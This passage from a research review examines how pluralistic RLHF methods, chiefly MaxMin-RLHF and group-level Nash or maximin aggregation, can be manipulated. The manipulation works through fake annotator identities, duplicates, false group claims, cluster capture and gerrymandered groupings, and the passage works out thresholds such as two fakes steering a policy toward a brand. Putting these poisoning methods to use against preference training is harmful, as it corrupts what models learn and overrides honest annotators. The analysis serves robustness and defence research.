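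Training models on separate groups' ratings produced modest differences. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on the chosen measures than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage over training on Black participants' ratings, and training on women's ratings gave a 3.4-point advantage over training on men's. The method of combining ratings had a stronger effect, as keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority verdict. A developer who groups annotators by demographics but takes a majority vote within each group could therefore lose much of the variation the groups were supposed to preserve.

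Some attributes are more informative than others. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tests models trained to answer on behalf of particular groups, using questions where two groups' most common answers differ. A model trained for Democrats gave the Democrats' answer about 29 percentage points more often than a model trained for another group did. The gap was about 25 points for Republicans. For people with middle incomes, it was only 4 points and could have been due to chance. Naming a group in the prompt without training on its answers hardly separated the groups.

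The choice of replies also affects whether differences between groups appear in the data. Ali and colleagues cite research by the team behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset, which compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. The preferences reflected in the models' answers varied much less than the people's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, argues that existing ways of collecting comparisons make some preferences impossible to learn. If annotators from two countries see only replies that reflect the same values, their choices may look alike even if their preferences differ.

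*MixDPO* (2026) models variation in preference strength and reports improvements over DPO across demographic subgroups in PRISM. It also warns that evaluation averages weighted by group size can conceal poor results for small groups. Reporting each group's result separately avoids this, but still hides disagreements between members of the same group.

Maximin can be easier to attack than a simple headcount when the groups don't reflect preferences. Suppose there are five groups of 100 people, and in each group 70 want answer A and 30 want B. Each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the developer wants one policy for everyone. Every group prefers A on average, so group-level Nash and maximin both always choose A, and the 150 people who want B get nothing.

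An attacker now adds identities to one group, and these identities all want B. The table shows the probability of answer A under each rule. The headcount rule maximises the average over all identities.

| Identities added to one group | Headcount | Group-level Nash | Group-level maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 201 | 0 | Just under 1 | 1/2 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.81 | 1/2 |

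An attacker who adds 41 identities gives B a majority in one group, which is enough to move maximin to an even split between the answers. Adding more identities to that group has no further effect on maximin. Under group-level Nash, the policy begins to change only after about 200 extra identities, and then changes gradually. A headcount does not change with 41 extra identities but can be completely reversed with 201, a number that barely affects group-level Nash.

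## Groups inferred from answers: MaxMin-RLHF

Demographic categories can put people with opposite preferences in the same group. A developer can instead group annotators by how they answer, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method requires only a record of which account gave which answers. It learns the groups and a reward model for each one, then trains a single policy to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off.

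### How the method works

The developer fixes the number of groups, K, in advance and starts with K reward models. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the groups settle:

1. For each annotator, multiply the Bradley–Terry probabilities that each reward model gives to that annotator's choices, and assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
2. Refit each reward model to the answers of the annotators now assigned to it.

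Suppose one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.336 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first model's group. Statisticians call this procedure hard expectation–maximisation (EM), because each annotator belongs entirely to one group at a time.

Policy training also proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and updates the policy to raise the lowest of these values. A different group may have the lowest value in the next round.

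This gives some protection against duplicates. Exact copies answer like their owner, so they tend to join the owner's group, where extra members don't change the minimum. The owner can't split them into several groups just by registering them separately. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that an annotator can still gain by lying. The number of identities also affects which groups the algorithm finds.

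The method also needs several answers from each account. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that finding types of annotators requires extra assumptions, and that the least a developer can record is which answers came from the same person. An attacker can make that record less useful by giving only a few answers from each of many accounts.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

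Chakraborty and colleagues first prove that a pooled reward model's error for a group with distinctive preferences has a lower bound proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data. This bound rises as the group's share shrinks, and is 82% higher at a share of one eleventh than at a half.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

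The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions such as choosing the reply that a primary-school pupil could easily understand, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could. Each of three datasets had two groups of 40 simulated users with opposed preferences, and each group was split into 30 users for training and 10 for testing. The method therefore had to sort 60 training users into two clusters, and by the fourth round it had assigned every user correctly.

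Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the ratio of users in the two groups that disagreed about difficulty, and trained a single reward model on the pooled data. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
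| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

About three quarters of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. At 2:1, the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss.

Duplicates can change the ratio in the same way. If two groups have 30 annotators each, adding 30 copies to one of them makes the ratio 2:1, and adding 270 makes it 10:1.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' replies with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. A win rate above 50% means that GPT-4 favoured the trained policy when judging by the group's preference.

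| Group's preference | MaxMin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 2:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a child (majority) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| Only for experts (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.5% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Informative (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Friendly (majority) | 57.8% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

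The MaxMin figures appear to come only from evenly split users, so the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, where MaxMin leads by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so most of these leads could be due to chance. The table also doesn't show how well MaxMin-RLHF works when one group outnumbers the other ten to one, the case that matters most for duplicates.

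### Cluster capture

Fixing the number of groups at K creates another weakness, because a few fake identities that answer in a distinctive way may form one of the K groups and force the algorithm to merge two real ones. Maximin then gives the fake group the same protection as everyone else combined. The example below is an analysis of the algorithm, not a published experiment.

Suppose there are 100 honest annotators in two groups of 50, called X and Y, and K is 2. In comparisons about tone, group X chooses the formal reply 60% of the time and group Y 40%. In comparisons about advertising, one reply mentions a certain brand and the other doesn't, and both groups choose the reply without the brand 90% of the time. The attacker's identities choose the branded reply 90% of the time and choose either tone with equal probability. Everyone answers the same number of comparisons of each kind, and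 the reward models can match any group's choice rates.

The algorithm now has two groups for three kinds of annotator. Merging any two kinds makes their answers harder to predict, which raises the total loss that step 2 is meant to minimise. If everyone answers one question of each kind, merging X and Y raises the total loss by 2.0. Putting one fake identity in Y's group raises it by 1.7, but putting two there raises it by 3.3. With two fakes, the loss is therefore lowest when they have their own group and X and Y are merged.

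The merged group appears indifferent to tone because its two halves cancel out. On advertising, its reward model scores the plain reply ln 9 (about 2.2 points) higher than the branded one, and the fake group's model scores the branded reply higher by the same amount. If both models are centred on zero and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the maximin policy mentions the brand in half of its replies. The attacker achieves this with two of the 102 identities. If the comparisons were pooled, the plain reply would still win 88% of them.

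But EM doesn't always find the best fit. If it starts with X and Y correctly separated, two fakes in Y's group hardly change that group's reward model, and typical members of Y stay in it. With 13 fakes, Y's model becomes so favourable to the brand that typical members of Y fit X's model better, so they move to X's group and leave the fakes in a group of their own.

| How often X and Y choose the formal reply | Fakes needed for capture to be the best fit | Fakes needed to break up a correct grouping |
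|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 2 | 13 |
| 70% and 30% | 6 | 43 |
| 80% and 20% | 15 | about 130 |

Capture is therefore much easier when the real groups are similar. Chakraborty and colleagues used sharply opposed instructions in their experiment, which makes capture look harder than it might be with real annotators, whose groups may overlap. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the best fit, a common precaution against bad starting points, would also help the attacker, because it would make the lower thresholds in the middle column more relevant.

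Step 2 pools answers, so a fake identity that answers ten times as many questions as an honest annotator has the effect of ten fakes. In the 70% and 30% case, five such identities could break up a correct grouping. A limit on answers per account would prevent this, but honest annotators are harder to place in the right group when they give fewer answers. In the 60% and 40% case, a member of Y who answers ten questions about tone has a 17% chance of choosing the formal reply at least six times and so looking more like a member of X. With 50 questions, the chance of choosing it more than half the time falls to about 6%.

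Raising K to 3 would let X and Y keep separate groups, so the policy would again have to balance their preferences about tone. But the fakes could form the third group without displacing X or Y, and the maximin policy would still mention the brand in half of its replies.

The result also depends on where each reward model's scale starts, just as the Nash product depends on the constant added to it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *MPO*, a method that combines policies already trained for separate preferences and needs less computation. They warn that a reward model with lower scores than all the others can largely determine the maximin policy. In the example, if the fake group's scores were all 2.2 points lower, the policy would mention the brand every time. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a constant from each reward model's scores for each prompt,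 based on how that reward model scores the starting model's replies. This removes an accidental advantage in the scale, but the maximin calculation still includes the fake group.

### What research on clustering says about the attack

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) tested similar attacks on single-linkage clustering, which builds groups by joining nearby points. Using malware samples and handwritten digits, they found that adding a relatively small percentage of points could seriously disrupt the groups. They also describe an earlier attack called bridging, which places points between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them. Single linkage is especially vulnerable because it joins clusters through their closest members. MaxMin-RLHF uses EM, which fits a model to each whole group, so we can't infer from these results how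 many fake annotators an attack on it would need.

A more general limit comes from Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*. They consider an algorithm that must estimate the centre of every real group after an attacker has added false data. If the false data outnumber a small group, the attacker can build clusters that look just like it. An algorithm that returns only as many estimates as there are real groups may therefore miss one. To be sure of including them all, it must return at least

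k + ε/w

estimates, where k is the number of real groups, ε is the share of false data and w is the smallest real group's share.

Suppose 1,000 identities consist of three real groups, of 600, 250 and 50, and 100 fakes. The fakes can pose as two more groups of 50, so the algorithm needs at least five estimates. Dmitriev and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to this minimum when the real groups are far enough apart and the developer knows a lower limit on their size.

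A longer list works well when the aim is to include every real group, but maximin has to account for every group on the list, including the two fake ones. The theory is also about the centres of clusters of data points, not reward models fitted to comparisons.

When the false data are fewer than the smallest real group and the groups are well separated, robust algorithms can recover the real groups without a longer list. The example in which a handful of fakes displaced a group of 50 therefore reflects a weakness of ordinary EM when groups are similar, not a limit on all methods.

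*Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) studies a similar loop that assigns machines to clusters and refits a model for each cluster, while hostile machines attack any cluster they choose. To limit the damage, it replaces the average of the machines' updates with the median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme values. This could limit the influence of fake annotators in a mostly honest group, but it would not help in a group made up entirely of fakes, because the median would also be fake.

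### Later methods and small groups

MaxMin-RLHF can also fail a real minority without any attack, because it must learn that group's rewards from little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%.

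Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns shared features from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on them, much as Zhong and colleagues' method does for declared parties. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error bound for each group's rewards then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas under MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks only as that group's own data grows.

The MaxMin-RLHF paper tests both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, both groups valued brevity, but the minority cared more about positive sentiment. For mathematics, both valued correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

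| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF came closer to these scores for the smallest minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics once the minority reached 15%.

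Duplicates can make the shortage of data worse. If a developer pays for 10,000 comparisons and divides them equally among accounts, 20 minority annotators out of 100 supply 2,000. If someone then adds 300 accounts to the majority, they supply only 500. If the developer instead pays for extra comparisons from the new accounts, the minority still supplies 2,000, but its share of the total falls.

SharedRep-RLHF should reduce this harm, but it could also help the developer's model learn the preferences of a very small fake group. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows each annotator's group, and suggest Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm when the groups are unknown. In that case, cluster capture could happen before SharedRep-RLHF begins.

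In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary hard EM can also overfit when a cluster has few users. Their method, PREC, groups users who label simulated robot movements as good or bad. To address the overfitting, it gives every user a small weight ν in the clusters to which they don't belong. The developer again fixes K, but trains a separate policy for each group, so a captured policy would reach only the users assigned to it.

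This leak is also a mild defence against capture. Suppose ν is 0.05 and the fakes have their own cluster in the earlier example. The 100 honest annotators have a total weight of 5 in that cluster, so its combined answers still favour the plain reply with four fakes, but favour the branded one with six. PREC outperformed single-policy and per-user methods when Kim and colleagues added random errors to the labels. Unlike an attacker's answers, however, random errors are not designed to form a cluster.

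Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, chose the number of groups from the data. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies, and collected 971 comparisons. Their algorithm summarised each rater by the replies they had chosen, tried two to six clusters, and selected three because that gave the best-separated clusters. Separate reward models for each cluster predicted 67.9% of choices, compared with 46.9% for a single model trained on all raters, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They did not train a policy.

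Even without an attacker, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.443 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Choosing the number of clusters, K, from the data may prevent a fake group from displacing a real one, but it could also let the attacker's answers add a cluster.

Setting K too low also causes problems. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods that learn rewards from demonstrations of simulated movement, and found that the learned rewards were worse when there were fewer clusters than real types of behaviour. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) questions the approach more broadly, because people's preferences can change and may not form stable groups. It proposes a small set of reward models that together represent the range of views,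 without assigning each annotator to a group.

None of the experiments by Chakraborty, Mukherjee, Kim or Gopinadh and their colleagues includes annotators who try to manipulate the grouping, and none of their methods sets a minimum group size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators have reason to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers, so developers should test a method that infers groups against such annotators before relying on it.

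A minimum group size would make capture only slightly harder. If every group had to contain at least 5% of identities, an attacker facing 100 honest annotators would need six fakes instead of two in the easiest case above. The same rule would prevent the 1% minorities that SharedRep-RLHF is meant to serve from having their own group.

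## Changing the result by moving annotators between groups

Clustering groups annotators by their answers. In most other systems, the developer assigns annotators to groups or annotators report their own group. Either method lets someone change the result by moving annotators between groups, without changing any honest answers.

Gerrymandering is drawing electoral district boundaries so that a preferred side wins. *Reverse Gerrymandering* (Lev and Lewenberg, 2019) studies the opposite case, where the boundaries stay fixed and participants move across them.

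### Nine annotators in three groups

Suppose five of nine annotators want answer A and four want B. As before, each annotator values the preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the policy answers A with probability p, and a group's value is its members' average. The developer divides the nine into three groups of three, which can split A's supporters in only three ways: 3-2-0, 3-1-1 or 2-2-1.

A group with three A-supporters has the value p. With two, the value is (2p + (1 − p))/3 = (1 + p)/3. With one it is (2 − p)/3, and with none it is 1 − p. Leaving out constant factors, the Nash products are:

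- 3-2-0: p(1 + p)(1 − p) = p − p³. The slope, 1 − 3p², is zero at p = 1/√3, or about 0.577.
- 3-1-1: p(2 − p)². The slope, (2 − p)(2 − 3p), is zero at p = 2/3.
- 2-2-1: (1 + p)²(2 − p). The slope, 3(1 + p)(1 − p), stays positive until p = 1, so the policy always answers A.

Individual-level Nash does not depend on the groups. It maximises p⁵(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at p = 5/9. Group-level maximin gives p = 1/2 in every case. At p = 1/2, each group has the value 1/2 whatever its mix, and moving p in either direction makes some group worse off because every split contains at least one group that leans towards A and one that leans towards B.

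| Split of A's supporters | Group-level Nash | Group-level maximin | Individual-level Nash | Majority vote by district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-0 | 0.577 | 0.5 | 0.556 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.556 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| 2-2-1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.556 | A wins, 2 to 1 |

The best split for an organiser who favours B depends on the rule. Under majority voting it is 3-1-1, because B's four supporters win two districts by two votes to one, with none left in the district B loses. In a larger example from *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021), 81 voters are divided into nine districts of nine, and 25 voters are enough to decide the result if there are five in each of five districts. With three districts of 27, it takes 28.

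Under group-level Nash, the same organiser would choose 3-2-0, which puts three of B's supporters in a group of their own. This would waste their votes in an election, but it protects them under Nash because a policy that always answers A gives their group zero value, which makes the whole product zero. When B's supporters are spread across groups that also contain A-supporters, no group's value reaches zero, and they lose this protection.

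Using the geometric mean of members' values inside each group would remove the organiser's advantage here. With groups of equal size, the group-level product is then a root of the individual-level product, so p is 5/9 for every split. With unequal groups, members of smaller groups have more weight, and the organiser can again gain by choosing who goes in which group.

### How hard it is to find a favourable split

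An organiser has to know how people will vote in order to gerrymander. A developer who has already collected annotators' comparisons has better information about their preferences than most political parties have about voters. The remaining obstacle is the number of possible splits. There are 280 ways to divide nine annotators into three groups of three, but more than 900 billion ways to divide 30 into three groups of ten.

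Several versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. *Divide and Conquer* (Lewenberg and Lev) considers an organiser who chooses where to put ballot boxes when everyone votes at the nearest one. *Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein, 2018) requires each district to be a connected part of a social network. *Gerrymandering* (Dey, 2020) starts from existing districts and gives a briber a budget for moving voters between them. This version is NP-complete even with two options if some moves cost more than others.

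Dey concludes that district elections are quite resistant to this kind of bribery. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and an organiser has to solve only one case, well enough to win. In simulations by Cohen-Zemach and colleagues, a greedy algorithm, which makes whichever change helps most at each step, often succeeded. Lewenberg and Lev applied a greedy algorithm to data from the 2015 Israeli and British elections.

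Small cases are also easy to search completely. An organiser who must open ballot boxes at four of 50 possible sites has only 230,300 combinations to check. *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* (Eiben, Fomin and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that, for a fixed number of parties, scales better than checking every combination.

In preference training, working out which annotators to move is often computationally easy. Dey gives fast algorithms for choosing which voters to move when every move uses the same amount of the budget and either the number of districts, the number of options or the budget is a small constant. With 100 annotators in five groups, there are about ten million ways to move three people, and an ordinary computer can check them all.

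With two answers and a Nash product, the search is even easier because only the number of A-supporters in each group matters. If 16 of the 30 annotators want A, the 900 billion divisions reduce to 18 distinct cases, which an organiser could work through by hand. Across these cases, p ranges from about 0.55 to 1.

An auditor also benefits when the computation is easy. Dey calls a partition robust if many voters would have to move before the winner changed. A developer with few groups could calculate the minimum number of voters who would have to move and publish it with the result.

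### When annotators choose their own groups

Annotators can also change the result by moving between groups. In the 3-2-0 split, p is 0.577. If one member of the unanimous A group moves to the unanimous B group, the first group has two A-supporters, the second has two A-supporters and one B-supporter, and the third has one A-supporter and three B-supporters. The Nash product is then proportional to p(1 + p)(3 − 2p), which is highest at p = 0.89. If a second A-supporter makes the same move, the product becomes proportional to p(1 + p)(3 − p), and the policy always answers A.

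Both annotators are real people who report their preferences honestly. They gain because the A group's value is p whether it has three members or one, and their presence in the B group keeps that group's value above zero when the policy always answers A.

Lev and Lewenberg model this kind of movement in district elections. Voters take turns, and each moves only if they would prefer the new overall result. Each district has a minimum and a maximum size. If these limits differ by one, the movement always stops in three of the four versions they analyse. The exception is the version where tied candidates share a district and voters care only about the overall winner. If the limits differ by two or more, voters may keep moving in a cycle.

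Such cycles were rare in simulations. Lev and Lewenberg ran 1,000 scenarios with 53 voters for each of 320 combinations of settings, and less than 0.7% of the runs failed to settle. Nearly all the rest settled within 13 moves. Voters who could also lie about their preferences when they moved did not do meaningfully better than those who could only move.

A stable arrangement can still be unfair. In the example with nine annotators, once the second A-supporter has moved, no single annotator can gain by moving, so movement stops and B's four supporters get nothing. A minimum group size of three would have prevented both moves.

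### Infiltration

An attacker with fake identities can do the same without taking supporters from other groups. Suppose ten annotators in one group want A and ten in another want B. Under every version of Nash, p is 1/2. The attacker then adds five identities that want B.

If the attacker places them in the B group, that group's value is still 1 − p and group-level Nash cancels out the extra numbers, as in the earlier examples. But if the attacker places them in the A group, its value becomes

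(10p + 5(1 − p))/15 = (1 + p)/3.

The Nash product is now proportional to (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p², which is highest at p = 0, so five fake annotators have removed all the influence of ten real people.

If each group's value is the geometric mean of its members' values, the A group's value is p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3). Multiplying by the other group's 1 − p gives p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(4/3), which is highest at p = 1/3. Individual-level Nash maximises p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁵, which gives p = 0.4.

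| Fakes added to the A group | Group averages | Geometric means inside groups | Individual-level Nash | Group-level maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Grouping makes this attack worse for two reasons. First, the fakes make up a third of the A group but only a fifth of all identities, so they have more influence within the group. Second, averaging lets the fakes' satisfaction offset the real members' loss. At p = 0, all ten A-supporters get nothing, but their group's average is still 1/3. Under individual-level Nash, the ten A-supporters contribute p¹⁰ to the product however many fakes there are, so p never reaches zero.

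The geometric mean avoids the second problem because it falls to zero if any member's value does. The same property makes it more sensitive to a single extreme identity, as the bargaining examples showed.

Maximin keeps p at 1/2 as long as the A group's real members outnumber its fakes. Both groups have the value 1/2 at p = 1/2 however many fakes join, and the A group still prefers a higher p. With 11 fakes, the A group's average favours B and p drops to zero. Group-level Nash has the same threshold if it uses the median member's value instead of the average, because the median stays at p while real members are in the majority. But a median also ignores honest minorities inside a group.

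Under group averages, an attacker in this example can reduce p to zero by adding half as many fakes as the target group has real members. The attacker would therefore target the smallest group that prevents the result they want.

### False claims of membership

When groups depend on what annotators say about themselves, an annotator may need only one false answer on a registration form to infiltrate another group. Survey researchers have found that people give such answers for small payments, even when they have no interest in the result.

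Wessling, Huber and Netzer warn that as many as 80% of the people who complete a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk may have misrepresented their identity, demographics or possessions to qualify. *Lie for a Dime* (2017) also found substantial misrepresentation on the platform in four studies. In a paid survey about flu vaccination, between 10% and 23% of participants misled researchers about their eligibility, according to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*. These figures come from studies that admitted only certain people, so they don't show how often annotators lie when people from every group are admitted and paid the same.

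Both Mechanical Turk studies found that the problem is worst for rare groups. This is because even a small percentage of outsiders can outnumber the real members. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 belong to a group, and 4% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to. The group then has 100 real members and 396 impostors, so impostors make up about 80% of it.

Impostors can weaken a group even if they have no common aim. Suppose every real member of one group wants A, every member of another wants B, and the impostors in the first group are split evenly between A and B. Under group-level Nash, p is 0.47 if impostors make up 10% of the first group and 0.43 if they make up 23%. If they make up more than two thirds of it, p is zero. Giving a rare group equal weight may therefore do very little to protect its real members.

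Selection for citizens' assemblies shows how rules that favour scarce groups can reward false claims. Organisers ask volunteers about features such as gender and political leaning, then choose a panel that meets a quota for each. The leximin rule makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Another rule maximises the Nash product of the probabilities. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that both rules raise low probabilities without limiting high ones. Volunteers who guess which features are scarce can make their own selection almost certain by claiming to have them.

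*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) discusses two alternatives. The first keeps every volunteer's chance of selection as close to equal as possible. This limits the gain from lying as much as any rule can, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection. The second makes the selection as random as the quotas allow, and it resists lying equally well under similar assumptions. A developer who fills quotas of annotators can choose between the same rules.

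Research on fairness in machine learning often assumes that people can't falsely claim to belong to a group. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) studies people who alter their data to get a better decision from a system that protects the worst-served group, but assumes they can't change their group. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, make the same assumption and still find that group protections can backfire. In their simplest model, people pass if their score is high enough, and they can inflate it slightly. A classifier designed to treat groups equally can then become less fair than an ordinary one, but only if it sets a higher pass mark. The higher mark excludes people from the advantaged group who had only just passed, but they can get back in by inflating their scores.

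### What is lost when each group sends one choice

A developer might reduce each group to a single choice, for example by majority vote, and then combine these choices. This can produce a poor result even if everyone is honest and nobody has tampered with the groups. Researchers measure the loss by distortion, which here is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total value to the chosen option's total value.

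*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) gives an example with seven voters and three options, a, b and c, whose total values are 3.9, 1.7 and 1.4. The voters form districts of three, two and two, and each district's weight equals its size. The largest district chooses c because its members value c at 1.2 in total and a at 1.1. The other two districts choose a and b respectively. Option c therefore wins with a weight of three, although it has the lowest total value and a is worth about 2.8 times as much.

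For m options and k districts of equal size, where each voter's values add up to 1, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the distortion can be as high as

- 1 + mk/2 if each district picks the option with the highest total value;
- 1 + 3m²k/4 if each district picks the option that most voters rank first.

With eight options and five districts, these limits are 21 and 241. Distortion was much lower with real preferences. In simulations using 100 people's ratings of eight jokes, dividing them at random into five districts raised the average distortion of first-choice voting by only 3.7%. But when the researchers generated 100 random divisions for each set of people and kept the worst, the average rose from 1.05 without districts to 4.81.

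Other research treats preferences as distances: voters prefer closer options, and the aim is to keep distances short. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, consider several aims, including a low average distance across groups and a low average distance for the worst-off group, which is the equivalent of group-level maximin. Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, improve many of the bounds. The table gives the best possible guarantees for procedures that use only voters' rankings.

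| Procedure | Average across groups | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | between 7 and 11 | 5 |
| Random choice between the groups' winners | just under 5 | 5 |
| Random choice inside groups and between them | just under 3 | 3 |

Without groups, the best procedure that uses no randomness guarantees an average distance within a factor of 3 of the best possible. Anshelevich and colleagues show that, even with exact distances, two-stage procedures without randomness can't guarantee a factor better than 3 for the average across groups, or better than about 2.41 for the worst-off group. Group-level Nash and maximin avoid this particular loss when the developer keeps each group's value for every policy until the final step.

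The procedure behind the last row of the table picks one voter at random from each group, then chooses at random among those voters' favourite options. With the nine annotators in equal groups, each has a one-in-nine chance of deciding, so p is 5/9 however the organiser arranges them. Adding duplicates to their owner's group doesn't change p either, if that group is unanimous. Infiltration still lowers p but can't reduce it to zero. The five fakes in the A group reduce it from 1/2 to 1/2 × 10/15 = 1/3.

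### Groups that look well served

A developer may choose groups that hide a badly served population. Suppose there are 100 young men, 100 young women, 100 older men and 100 older women. All the young women and older men want A, and all the young men and older women want B. If the developer's groups are men, women, younger people and older people, each group is evenly divided and has value 1/2 under any policy. A policy that always answers A is therefore optimal under both Nash and maximin, even though it gives young men and older women nothing.

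Kearns and colleagues (2018) called this problem fairness gerrymandering, a term that applies even when nobody drew the groups deliberately. They propose protecting a large family of overlapping groups, including intersections such as young men. In the example, adding the four intersections to the list makes p = 1/2 the best policy under both rules.

To apply the remedy, Kearns and colleagues train a model against an auditor, an algorithm that searches for the group the model treats worst. They show that this search is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution, although standard learning methods can often find badly treated groups in practice.

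The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 complete combinations. If a group's definition can leave any attribute out, there are 59,049 groups, and each annotator belongs to 1,024 of them. A developer with 1,000 annotators would average less than one annotator per complete combination, and could not estimate most of these groups' preferences reliably.

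An attacker also needs few fake identities to take over a small intersection. A group of 200 might contain an intersection with only four real members, where five fakes would be a majority. If the developer applies maximin to every intersection, those five identities could determine the lowest group value. Finer groups hide fewer real minorities, but they also take fewer fakes to control. A minimum group size limits this vulnerability but leaves the smallest intersections unprotected.

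### Fixed, restricted and random groups

A developer can make gerrymandering harder by fixing the groups before collecting any comparisons and assigning annotators according to verified records, such as country of residence. An organiser then can't fit the groups to known answers, and annotators can't switch groups later. But someone still has to choose the attribute. The same nine annotators might split 3-2-0 by country, giving p = 0.58, and 2-2-1 by age, giving p = 1. Demographic attributes predict individual preferences only loosely, so it is also hard to say which grouping is the natural one.

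Even when group boundaries are fixed, an organiser can influence who takes part. Fitzsimmons and Lev (2020), in *Selecting Voting Locations for Fun and Profit*, study an organiser who chooses polling places when voters will travel only a limited distance. They note that distance can stand for any kind of effort, such as filling in a form on paper or online. A developer could similarly change a country's group value, without moving anyone, by offering the task only in one language or during certain hours.

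Limits on switching are useful when people have legitimate reasons to change groups, such as moving to another country. A developer could keep an annotator's earlier answers in the old group and count new ones in the new group only from the next training run. This would remove the quick gains in the nine-annotator example, but someone willing to wait could still gain. Limits on group size also restrict infiltration. If the group of ten A-supporters had room for only two more identities, the fakes could lower p to 0.375 but not to zero. However, an attacker who registers early could fill the places before honest annotators arrive.

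Random assignment prevents both the organiser and the annotators from choosing who goes where. With nine annotators, it has a 64% chance of producing a 2-2-1 split, a 21% chance of 3-1-1 and a 14% chance of 3-2-0. The average p is therefore 0.87 under group-level Nash, compared with 0.556 under individual-level Nash. Under majority voting by district, B would win 21% of the time.

Larger random groups vary less, but each one resembles the whole population. Nash and maximin then always choose the majority's answer, as they do with demographic groups that don't reflect preferences.

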